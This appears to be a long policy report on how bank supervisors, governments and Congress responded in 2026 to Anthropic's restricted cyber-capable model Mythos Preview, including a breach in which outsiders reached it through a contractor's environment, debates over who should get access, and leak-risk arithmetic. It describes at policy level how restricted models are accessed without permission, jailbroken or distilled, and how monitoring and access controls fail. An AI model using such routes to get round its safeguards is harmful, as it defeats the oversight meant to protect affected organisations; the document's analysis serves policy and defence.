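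New Zealand's NCSC, a separate agency from its British namesake, listed questions for organisations to ask themselves, including how quickly they could fix flaws in their own programs, what assurance they had from outside suppliers, and what happened the last time they rehearsed an incident. It advised technical staff to patch often and prioritise exposed systems. In June, its *Frontier AI* (2026) added more guidance on managing the flow of newly discovered flaws. By then, Japan had set up the task force that the US House members mentioned in their letter.

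None of these April statements set a deadline or created a new rule. They use the verbs "urge", "expect" and "monitor", and except for Singapore's, they contain little that a supervisor could later check. APRA was firmer on 30 April, when it threatened enforcement as a result of its earlier review.

### Horne and Jarvis at CYBERUK

On 22 April Horne and Jarvis spoke at the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow. Horne said that the new models were rapidly making it possible to find and exploit existing vulnerabilities at scale. According to ADS Advance's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026), he said the models would expose software companies that shipped flawed code, organisations that patched slowly or incompletely, and those "failing to grasp the nettle" of replacing old systems. He thus put much of the blame on neglect that predated Mythos Preview.

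In an interview with Sky News that day, Horne called models like Mythos "warning shots" and asked organisations to act with ten times the urgency. But Horne did not regard AI as a national security threat at present, because the models were exposing more vulnerabilities rather than inventing new kinds of attack. The two positions are compatible if the old remedies still work and organisations only need to apply them much faster. They are harder to reconcile for systems that nobody can patch, which Horne said AI would also expose. The advice for those systems amounts to replacing them, and acting with more urgency helps only to a limited extent.

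In an article for the NCSC, Horne wrote that AI would make flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit, but that the eventual effect could be positive if technology suppliers used the same tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. If a supplier finds and fixes a flaw before shipping a product, its customers don't have to patch it.

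Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, announced £90 million for cyber resilience, including practical help for small and medium-sized businesses, and asked every major organisation to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, due to open that summer. Signatories would publicly commit to making their boards responsible for security, joining the NCSC's free warning service and requiring suppliers to hold the Cyber Essentials certificate. The pledge is voluntary, but it uses large companies' buying power to reach suppliers that the government doesn't regulate.

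Jarvis thought ordinary commercial products would not be enough to protect critical networks. The government wanted its own AI systems that could find and repair vulnerabilities without waiting for a person, and Jarvis asked the leading AI companies to develop them with the state. "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy," Jarvis said. The request makes Britain's defences depend partly on the companies whose models created the concern, so their ability to keep such models secure would matter a good deal. Jarvis didn't discuss that or mention the breach anywhere in the speech.

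### The pause in US cyber examinations

On a Tuesday in April, apparently the 21st, the Senate Banking Committee asked Kevin Warsh, the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, about Bessent and Powell's meeting with the banks. Warsh said the Fed needed to get ahead of the worst scenarios, FedScoop reported.

A month later, the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, were pausing some cyber-related examinations of the largest banks, according to Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*. In an examination, government inspectors review a bank's systems and controls and can demand improvements. People familiar with the matter said the pause was meant to give banks time to strengthen their systems while they and the regulators tested the new technology. The OCC was running its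 own trial of Mythos Preview.

Delaying examinations fits the case for immediate repair, because preparing for one presumably takes up the time of security staff who would otherwise be fixing flaws. Jamie Dimon said that JPMorgan had perhaps hundreds of people working on the problem full time. At some large banks, the initial alarm had given way to a long list of tasks after several weeks of testing. A delay might also improve the examinations, since inspectors who had used the model would know better what to look for.

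Only unnamed people have explained the pause in examinations. The OCC declined to comment and the Fed had no immediate comment, so neither has publicly confirmed the reason for the pause, its length or the number of examinations involved. The same people said that examiners were still in contact with the banks about cybersecurity and that a delay did not mean less oversight. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had said in general terms earlier in May that the Fed would find effective ways to supervise banks for technologies such as Mythos, but she did not mention a pause.

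Other examinations continued, and by mid-June the OCC and the Fed were discussing AI in every routine bank examination, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. Examiners asked what technical limits banks put on their models, how people reviewed the results and whether the bank could shut a system down in an emergency. These questions concern the AI that banks use themselves, such as in lending and customer checks. A bank could answer all of them well and still be slow to patch its servers, so they are a poor substitute for a cyber examination. The Daily Record (2026) reported on 12 June that regulators were also trying to assess how banks were coping with Mythos, and that the agencies planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, which would not impose any rules.

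### Warren's objection

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thought the government was making banks less safe at the worst possible time. Her 3 June letter to Bessent criticises a broad programme of deregulation that began before anyone outside Anthropic was talking about Mythos. It does not mention the examination pause or the breach.

Part of Warren's complaint was about staff. The letter cites an October 2025 newspaper report that the Fed planned to cut its supervision workforce by 30%. CISA had lost almost a third of its workforce in 2025. Banks can have CISA scan their internet-facing systems and tell them in confidence about the weaknesses it finds. Warren argued that a smaller CISA could do less of this. In Britain, by contrast, Jarvis was putting new money into similar support.

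Warren also wanted stronger rules on searching for flaws. She asked whether the Treasury had reviewed the requirements for penetration tests, which are staged attacks that look for weak spots, and for bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. A Pentagon bounty programme that started in 2016 had uncovered more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Bounties would help a bank that does not know where its flaws are, but would do little for one that already has more reports than it can handle. Mythos Preview was likely to leave more banks with too many reports.

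Her most technical argument concerned the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice". Under US law, regulators who find such a practice at a bank can order it to stop, fine it in some circumstances or, in extreme cases, end its deposit insurance. Congress never defined the phrase. Some courts have used a 1966 description by John Horne, then a banking regulator, which refers to the "possible consequences" of imprudent conduct. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, proposed a narrower definition, under which harm to the bank's finances would have to be both "likely" and material, meaning more than minor.

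Suppose an examiner finds a bank running its payments on servers whose manufacturer no longer issues patches. The servers have a known flaw, but nobody has attacked them yet. The examiner could point to what an attacker might do under the 1966 description, but would have to show under the proposed definition that serious financial harm was likely if the bank kept using the servers. Warren argued that this would often be difficult when a vulnerability had been discovered but not exploited, and that the cost of a particular weakness was just as hard to predict.

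Another Senate Banking Committee page (2026) shows that Warren had made the same objection on 6 February, two months before the announcement of Mythos Preview. She also argued then that the proposal conflicted with the law, because Congress had set explicit likelihood thresholds in other parts of the same section but not in this one. Mythos gave her a concrete example of the kind of danger she already thought the rule would miss.

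### What the regulators decided

Bessent does not appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to an answer is the final rule that the OCC and the FDIC issued on 27 August, which does not respond to Warren's letter but addresses the same objection. Several people had raised it in the public consultation, warning that examiners who had to wait until harm was likely would often be too late to prevent it, and that the test would stop examiners from acting on unlikely but very damaging events.

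The OCC and FDIC kept the word "likely" in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which explains that the chance of harm must be more than speculative or merely possible. The agencies declined to set a percentage because nobody can calculate the probability of future events that precisely. An examiner therefore does not have to prove that harm is more likely than not.

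They also said that whether a cybersecurity vulnerability counts as an unsafe practice depends on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and whether other safeguards make up for the weakness. They gave unsupported operating systems and poor patch management, which attackers commonly exploit, as an example of a weakness that other safeguards may not cover. Horne and OSFI had very similar worries, and an examiner could cite this example in the case of the unpatched servers.

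Examiners also have a milder tool, a formal warning called a "matter requiring attention", which goes to the bank's board and obliges the bank to act. They can issue one if harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or foreseeable conditions. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin for banks, says this standard narrows the grounds for a warning but still lets examiners identify risks early. If the risk falls short of this standard, an examiner can only offer an informal observation, which the bank is free to ignore. Failing to act on a formal warning is not in itself an unsafe practice, so regulators would have to meet the higher test for an unsafe practice before they could punish a bank for it.

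Warren was right that the new definition leaves less room to act, but her June letter omits this lower bar for warnings. The definition's effect on cybersecurity also depends on how fast attackers adopt AI. If supervisors are correct that tools like Mythos Preview will soon be widespread, attackers are more likely to exploit any given unpatched flaw, and examiners will find it easier to meet the "likely" test. They might still struggle to show that the harm would be material. Chang and colleagues estimate that even an extremely bad year of routine incidents would cost the 100 largest banks together only 0.41% of their revenue. The rule's lower threshold for larger and riskier banks may partly offset this difficulty.

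For shared suppliers, the most important gap is that the rule leaves out systemic risk. Some of those consulted wanted the agencies to consider harm to the financial system as a whole, but the agencies answered that systemic risk "is a separate concept from safety and soundness". They did expect a sharper focus on serious financial risks to strengthen the system too. An examiner who applies the definition therefore looks at one bank's finances at a time. A flaw in a cloud service that would do moderate damage to 90 banks at once could be a grave danger to the system and still fall short of the test at each bank.

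The Fed did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The law firm Orrick gave the rule's effective date as 2 November in *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

Warren tried again before then. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she called on the regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, because they could hinder oversight as AI-enabled risks grew. The article gives the day only as a Friday, which was 23 October at the latest, since the article was online by the next day. The reference to recent policies suggests that she spoke after the agencies adopted the rule in August.

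### From patching to recovery

By October supervisors were pressing banks harder, though still mostly in private. Three US regulators, including the Fed, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, relied on AI agents for cyber defence, and could control systems that act increasingly on their own.

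The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pushing banks to improve their plans for recovering from successful attacks, because they feared that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had previously thought. A senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. These accounts come from unnamed people, as with the examination pause, but the shift in emphasis to recovery makes sense. A bank can practise restoring its payments from a clean backup even if it hasn't heard of a flaw or can't rewrite its cloud provider's software.

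## The dispute over how many defenders should have the model

Supervisors were telling banks to find their own weaknesses immediately, and Mythos Preview was probably the best tool for that, but few banks had access to it. Bankers and officials outside the first group asked Anthropic to give more organisations access, while others thought each new user made another leak more likely. The breach is an obvious example for the argument against wider access, although it supports that argument less than it first appears to.

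### Banks inside and outside the programme

JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had named, but at least four others had the model by 21 April. David Solomon, Goldman Sachs's chief executive, told analysts, "We have the model," and said the bank was working closely with Anthropic on it. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley said his bank was "permissioned on Claude Mythos Preview". Sims and colleagues reported, citing unnamed sources, that Citigroup was using it for internal tests and that Bank of America had been part of Project Glasswing from the start.

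Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage, and one source expected them to raise this with the US Treasury. Sewing of Deutsche Bank, however, said that everyone was trying to get access, but "it's right that access is limited for now". Senior banking and regulatory sources knew of no European institution with the model at that point, so the restriction he defended apparently excluded his own bank.

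Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, disagreed in a speech in Rome on 21 April. Koranyi reported in *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* that Nagel wanted every relevant institution to have such technology to prevent "competitive distortions". This is mainly an argument about fair competition and does not settle whether wider access would make the banking system safer.

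Nagel's colleague Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, made the security argument a few days later. He said the banks he had met were well aware of the threat, but without the model they could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". Canepa reports in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* that Theurer wanted the European Commission and European governments to officially ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", for access. Theurer also worried that businesses without such technology could come to depend on state help.

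Theurer makes the strongest case for wider access, because every large bank has written some of its own software and connected its systems in its own way. If Deutsche Bank had a list of flaws found at JPMorgan, it would learn about the products both banks buy, but little about the code that only Deutsche Bank runs.

The American banks' experience supports him. By mid-May the model had found hundreds to thousands of flaws ranked low to moderate, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). It was especially good at chaining, or combining several minor flaws into a serious attack. To take a made-up case, one flaw might reveal the names of staff accounts, a second might let an intruder into one of them, and a third might let that account change its own permissions. A bank that ranks flaws one at a time could leave all three near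 the bottom of its repair list. The banks were now patching in days some flaws that might previously have waited weeks. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment on the banks' findings.

Theurer's argument weakened somewhat as other tools improved. Fortune (2026) reported that by early May OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which did almost as well as Mythos Preview in a British government test of a complete cyberattack. Anthropic also offered Claude Security, a scanning product that used its public models, to a wider set of organisations. A bank without Mythos Preview could therefore begin a serious search for vulnerabilities, though it could not be sure of finding everything that Mythos Preview would.

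### Requests from Europe and Asia

Anthropic did not reject the requests from abroad. On 26 April, Reuters' *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) quoted people who expected European and British banks to get the model within days or weeks, once Anthropic had checked that it could provide access securely. But at the end of May, Bailey said that British banks still had not worked out access, according to Kutler and Weldon's *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He thought the risks could spill over between countries so easily that a "single sort of national approach" would not work.

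Japan's three largest banks asked the American government for access. Officials from MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank met Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and the US side signalled that it would consider the request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The next day, a source quoted in Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) expected the banks to have the model by the end of the month. Retail Banker International reported that India's national payments body was also seeking early access with a few banks so that they could look for flaws before any wider release.

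The Japanese banks wanted a private company's product but discussed it with the US Treasury Secretary. Theurer had also assumed that Washington had a say. Foreign banks therefore had reason to fear that their access would depend on relations with the United States as well as on their own security.

### Why access helps a small bank less

In her 27 April speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that "banks of all sizes have expressed concern about access to the Mythos model". She acknowledged that smaller banks may lack the resources of larger ones, though she was speaking about AI in general. She said that regulators would keep banks informed about the risks and refine their approach to cybersecurity, but she did not promise to get them the model. By 15 April, the ICBA, the association of American community banks (small,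 mostly local lenders), had already taken its members' concerns to Glasswing partners, the Treasury and the White House (ICBA, 2026).

Cost was one obstacle. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, five times the prices of its best widely available model, although its free credits covered much of the early use. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. One of Reuters' sources said that small banks also lacked the processing power. Customers used Mythos Preview on computers run by Anthropic or a cloud company, so the source may have meant the equipment and staff needed to run tests and sort through the results.

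Skill was another obstacle. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a security company and launch partner, said his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how best to use the model before looking for a single bug. *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* (Dortch, 2026) points out that community banks do not have the developers and software staff that large banks employ.

Small banks buy most of their important software. Ryan Hildebrand, the chief innovation officer of Bankwell Bank, said in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that a bank's weak points lay with the suppliers of its core processing, digital banking and loan application systems. If one of these suppliers uses the model to repair its code, all its customers benefit. Mozilla said in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. People who installed the updates were better protected without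 using the model themselves.

It may therefore be safer and more useful to give the model to one supplier than to each of the hundreds of small banks it serves. Small banks would still need to hear about flaws quickly. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant, advised banks outside the programme to make sure their suppliers were contractually and technically able to send early warnings as well as patches. The large banks were also sharing findings with smaller ones. Neither arrangement would help with mistakes in how a small bank had set up its own systems, which its suppliers may never see.

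### The gaps at CISA and the Federal Reserve

On 21 April, the day Bloomberg reported the breach, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that CISA did not have the model. The National Security Agency had it, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the agency could not test it. Companies that operate power plants, banks and other critical services often rely on CISA for information about threats and help deciding what to fix first.

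Tech Brew combined the two stories in an unflattering headline, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. (Discord is the chat service the group used.) The two failures had different causes, and giving CISA the model would not have stopped the breach. The outsiders got in through a contractor's permissions. Nobody has publicly explained why CISA was left out, and Axios could not establish whether staff cuts and upheaval at the agency had slowed it down.

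CISA got full access to the model in early June, two months after its launch, according to two people quoted in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). One of them, a US official, said the White House's cyber director had not yet set clear rules for how the agency should use it. Technology leaders elsewhere in the federal government had privately complained that the director's office had not briefed them properly on using the model to scan for vulnerabilities.

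The Federal Reserve waited longer for access. Kevin Warsh, by then its chairman, told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for it, more than three months after Bessent and Powell had warned the banks. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. He wanted the Fed and other institutions to have a whole range of new models, not only Mythos. The CNBC story *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) could not establish whether the Fed had received the model by 21 July, and the Fed declined to comment.

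For those three months, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had a tool that their supervisor, the Fed, lacked. Fed examiners could ask a bank what the model had found, but could not run it themselves to check whether the bank had searched thoroughly enough. The Fed also has its own systems to protect. Without Mythos Preview, it could still have repaired known flaws and searched for others with public models. Warsh's remark suggests that somebody else in the government had influence over access, but he did not say who.

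### The case for a small group

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen." By his count, only about 40 companies had the model, but he thought thousands of people inside them could probably use it. He said that adding to "this elite group" made the model more likely to reach someone who should not have it. He also claimed, without offering direct evidence, that China must already have gained access.

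The breach doesn't support this argument well, because the group apparently got in through an Anthropic contractor, not a Glasswing partner. It might well have happened even if Anthropic had admitted half as many partners. Lindner's more general point still holds, because anyone with legitimate access can become a way in, whether they are a contractor who helps develop a model or a customer who uses it.

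The White House also wanted to keep the group small, at least for a time. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, for a total of around 120. An administration official confirmed the opposition that night, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

One concern was security, but the public record contains almost no further detail. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* described it as concern about possible misuse. A White House official told the Journal that the administration was balancing innovation with security.

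The other concern was computing power. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less of it than its competitors. The company had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. Until then, more users could slow the government's own work with the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying, "Compute is not a constraint," and added that talks with the government about admitting more organisations were continuing. Neither side published figures that would settle the matter.

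The worry about computing power has nothing to do with leaks. It would apply equally to a harmless model that the government found useful, and it would disappear once Anthropic had more computers. Of the White House's reasons, only the first supports Lindner's position, and officials barely explained it.

It is also unclear whether the breach influenced the White House. The Next Web wrote that the breach had "intensified government anxiety" about letting in more users, but quoted no official saying so. Lowenkron and Anderson mentioned the breach in their article, but the officials they cited did not. A connection is plausible because the objection became public only eight days after Bloomberg's story.

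Even people who favoured tight access expected it to give defenders only limited time. In early May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that other AI companies were one to three months behind and Chinese models perhaps six to twelve. According to Fortune, he also said that Anthropic had identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and that only a small fraction had been fixed.

Both sides can use these estimates. A leak in the first few months could do the most damage because so many flaws would still be unpatched, but a bank that has to wait three months for the model may lose its entire head start. The benefit of wider access depends largely on whose code the new users would search. Anthropic wrote in June that the slowest part of the work was now checking, reporting and patching flaws, not finding them. Another hundred organisations searching the same open-source programs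 would mostly add to the volunteers' backlog, whereas organisations searching their own code would bring their own engineers to do the repairs.

### How more users change the odds

Lindner's argument can be illustrated with invented numbers, since nobody has published how many people could use Mythos Preview or how often such people let outsiders in. Suppose that 2,000 people have permission, that each has a 0.01% chance of letting an outsider in over the life of the programme, and that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely.

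Each person then has a 99.99% chance of causing no leak. The chance that none of the 2,000 causes one is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one leak. In general, if each of *n* people has a chance *p* of causing a leak, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Authorised people | Each person's chance of causing a leak | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
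| 2,000 | 0.01% | 18% |
| 9,500 | 0.01% | 61% |
| 9,500 | 0.002% | 17% |

With 9,500 people, a leak becomes more likely than not, even though each person is as careful as before. This is what Lindner meant, and it holds for any programme that grows without changing its controls. The last row shows that if Anthropic made each person five times less likely to cause a leak, for example by tying access to a particular work computer, the larger group would be slightly less likely to leak than the original one.

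Users' chances of causing a leak are not independent, because many people may work through the same vendor environment, where one bad setting could expose all their accounts. If risks are linked this way and the average risk per user stays the same, a leak is less likely than the formula suggests but can let in more outsiders. The number of users can also be a poor guide because some users pose more risk than others. A contractor with broad permissions may be a far greater risk than a bank engineer who can use the model only from a guarded network.

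The formula also treats every leak as equally bad, whether it lasts an hour or a month. In the invented example, the average number of leaks is 0.2 for the small group and 0.95 for the large one. If Anthropic needs 14 days to find and close each leak in the small group, outsiders have access for 2.8 days on average. If it needs one day in the large group, the average is 0.95 days, so the larger programme would expose the model for less time despite leaking more often.

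Detection was slow in April, and monitors that look only for attacks would not have sped it up much. To close leaks within a day, Anthropic would also need to check who is using an account and from where, but even one day could be enough for someone to obtain a working exploit.

Finally, the calculation counts the risks of access but not the benefits. Each flaw that a new partner fixes is one that an intruder can no longer exploit, whether with a leaked Mythos Preview or a rival's model. Giving access to ten careful engineers at a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals might reduce the total danger, even if it slightly raises the chance of a leak. Giving access to ten people at a firm with no code of its own to repair is much less likely to do so.

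### The enlargement of June 2026

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, more than twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. The company said it had first worked closely with the US government, among others, for several weeks. It did not say whether the White House had withdrawn its objection or, if so, why.

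Anthropic chose organisations where losing control of the software would be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Kutler and Weldon reported that one was Broadridge Financial Solutions, which provides technology to much of the financial industry. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA also received access.

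Australian government agencies and companies also joined the programme. Until then it had been limited to the British and US governments and around 50 American companies, according to Libatique's *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*, which drew on a report by the broadcaster ABC. If that is right, the European banks that in late April had expected the model within days or weeks were still waiting at the start of June.

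Anthropic's answer to the problem Lindner had raised was to make each new organisation meet its security requirements before using the model. It did not list the requirements in its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were. It also did not say whether it had imposed similar requirements on the contractors who help to develop its models, although the breach had come through one of them.

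The enlargement shows that Anthropic did not see the breach as a reason to keep the group small, but also that it was not aiming for the equal access Nagel wanted. A community bank would hardly qualify under a test based on harm to 100 million people, but the company that runs its payment software might. Small banks would probably benefit more from their supplier having access than from having it themselves, as long as the supplier passes on what it learns. Large banks with a lot of their own code have a better case for direct access. It is hard to explain on security grounds why the Fed was still waiting in July.

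About 200 organisations was still a tiny number compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic expected would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. No company could vet and supervise that many users as closely as the first 50. Anthropic said that releasing such abilities generally would require much stronger safeguards that blocked attackers without hindering defenders, and that to its knowledge no AI developer had yet built them. Later that month it released Fable 5, a constrained version of its newer Mythos 5 model, for general use, but it switched both off for a time under the US export order of 12 June. Technology leaders protested in a letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported.

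## The case in the US Congress for federal oversight of cyber-capable models

According to AllMind AI's summary of an interview, Representative Seth Magaziner called for a federal AI framework after the breach and praised Anthropic for warning people about the risk and working with the Pentagon. Searches found no recording or transcript of the interview, so its exact date is unknown. The summary omits what he wanted the framework to contain.

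People can praise Anthropic and still want a law. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that no law had required the company to hold Mythos Preview back, and no federal agency had the authority to review such a model before its release. A less cautious company could have sold an equally capable model to anyone. Parikh acknowledged that people in the industry would rather trust responsible companies than give the government more power over a commercial technology.

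The breach weakens the case for leaving companies to restrict their own models, because Anthropic had chosen to restrict its model and outsiders used it anyway. A legislator could have concluded that the government should set security standards for companies with such models. Few members of Congress made this argument. Most were more worried that criminals or China would get comparable tools, or that American agencies would lack them.

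### The House letter of 13 May

Thirty-five members of the House of Representatives came closest to making the case for federal oversight of cyber-capable models when they wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, led the group of 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026).

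The lawmakers were mainly concerned that AI models could now find more flaws than companies and agencies could handle. They wanted Cairncross to bring government and industry together, and CISA to coordinate repairs. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), contains seven requests.

| Subject | What the members asked for |
|---|---|
| 1. Vulnerability reports | A plan for receiving, checking, merging and ranking a flood of AI-generated reports |
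| 2. Critical software | A protected way to identify the programs that much other software depends on |
| 3. Repairs | Free or cheap early access to AI models for people who maintain widely used software, and help for infrastructure operators in installing patches |
| 4. Sensitive findings | Rules on what to publish, what to share only with vetted defenders and what to keep within government |
| 5. Early access | A voluntary framework under which AI companies let vetted defenders use their models early |
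| 6. Sudden jumps in capability | A process for spotting them, and plans for emergencies |
| 7. Legal obstacles | A list of the barriers that Congress would have to remove |

Some of these requests conflict, as the members knew. A list of the most important software would help defenders decide where to start, but the members did not want the government to publish "a target map for adversaries". They also asked whether the government should adapt its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which US agencies use to decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret for their own use. A model that finds thousands of flaws could force agencies to make that choice far more often.

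The members mentioned the breach in a passage about who should have access to Mythos Preview. Citing a Reuters summary of Bloomberg's story, they wrote that outsiders had "reportedly" used the model through a third-party vendor environment. They noted that this was not theft of the model's weights, but called it "emblematic of a broader reality". They wrote that restricted systems become targets soon after people learn what they can do, and that China would almost certainly try to obtain, copy or steal comparable ones.

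Bloomberg's reporting supports the point about speed but is much less informative about China. A foreign intelligence service would have different aims and methods from the April group, and would probably prefer the model's weights.

The members had separate evidence of the threat from China in a White House memo of 23 April, which accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities. The developer only needs a way to send the stronger model many requests, for example through accounts in other people's names. Unauthorised users can therefore partly copy a model without stealing its weights. Nobody has reported that the April group collected answers for this purpose.

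### Vendor environments and plans for another breach

The requests on early access and on emergencies are the two that bear most directly on what happened in April.

The access framework was to set out which defenders qualified, how companies vetted them, what they could use a model for and how companies withdrew access from anyone who misused it. The members also wanted it to clarify "how third-party vendor environments are secured" and, where appropriate, to cover customer identity checks, tighter controls on accounts with special privileges, monitoring that respects users' privacy, and rapid withdrawal of access.

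Not all of these measures would have helped in April. Identity checks would probably have done little, because the contractor's worker had genuine permissions. Tighter controls on privileged accounts might have kept the group out, for instance by letting contractors open only the models they needed for their current task. Rapid withdrawal works once somebody notices the misuse, and Anthropic may have learned of it only from Bloomberg, two weeks after it began.

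It is also uncertain whether the framework would have applied to the contractor. The members had in mind defenders whom AI companies give early access, such as browser and phone makers, but the April group got in through a firm working for Anthropic. The members probably meant to include such firms, since they said the breach happened in a "third-party vendor environment". A company that wanted a lighter burden could still argue that a framework for defenders' access covers only defenders and their suppliers.

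The framework would be voluntary, so a company could decline to take part. The letter proposes no inspections or penalties. Cairncross's office coordinates policy and cannot impose rules on companies by itself, which may explain why the members did not ask it to. They raised compulsion only for software repairs, asking whether the government had enough legal power for "involuntary patching" when an attack was imminent and ordinary patching was not feasible.

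The members listed several emergencies that Cairncross should plan for, including unauthorised access to a restricted model, the theft of weights, the successful distillation of a Mythos-class model, and the release of a comparable American model with weak safeguards or none. They did not specify what a plan should contain. A useful one would at least set out whom a company has to tell about a breach, how quickly, and who checks its account. In April the public learned of the breach from a journalist. The members did ask for a way to brief Congress promptly, but about new capabilities rather than breaches.

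They wanted a staff briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45. The first deadline fell on 12 June, the day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models. It is unclear whether Cairncross's office met either deadline.

### Briefings, and pressure for more access

On 23 April, two days after Bloomberg's story, Anthropic gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA. A committee aide called it "proactive engagement", and Anthropic said that it regularly briefed congressional staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, which does not mention the breach. OpenAI, whose models were not involved in the breach, briefed the same staff separately that day and held several other briefings in Congress that week. This makes it more likely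 that the committee wanted to hear about cyber-capable models in general, although the timing of Anthropic's briefing suggests a response to the breach.

The same article quotes Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, just after a separate briefing on jailbroken models, meaning models whose users have got around the built-in safeguards. He said that Congress was "light years behind" and found it frightening how easily the wrong person could get hold of such tools. He was talking about products that were already easy to obtain, not Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld.

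On 13 May, the day of the letter to Cairncross, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos Preview to committee members in a closed session. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said the session had "made clear that we have entered a new era of cyber threats" (Nickel and Miller, 2026, *New era of cyber threats*, Politico). Ogles missed it, as did Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Ogles planned a public hearing on the subject and the committee's Democrats requested a classified briefing.

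The members who attended asked whether the government was using the model, where CISA stood, and how the Pentagon's supply-chain label was affecting Anthropic's dealings with other agencies. According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), they also discussed how to keep advanced chips out of China and what such models would mean for water systems and other services with little money for security. One attendee said they also discussed safeguards for advanced models. Few details of the session are public, so the breach may have come up, but neither CyberScoop nor Government Executive mentions it. The committee aide's main conclusion was that federal agencies urgently needed access to the best American models.

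Two House Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania, had already made that case for the armed forces. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, public by 22 April, they complained that the Pentagon's label was keeping the military and its contractors from tools private companies were using. "We're blocking our own military from using them," Whitesides said, according to his office in *Reps. Whitesides, Houlahan Demand Pentagon Explain Cybersecurity Capability Gap*.

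They asked Hegseth five questions:

- whether the Pentagon had checked that the flaws Mythos Preview found in systems it relies on had been repaired;
- how it made sure that its purchasing rules did not hand an advantage to adversaries who face no such restrictions;
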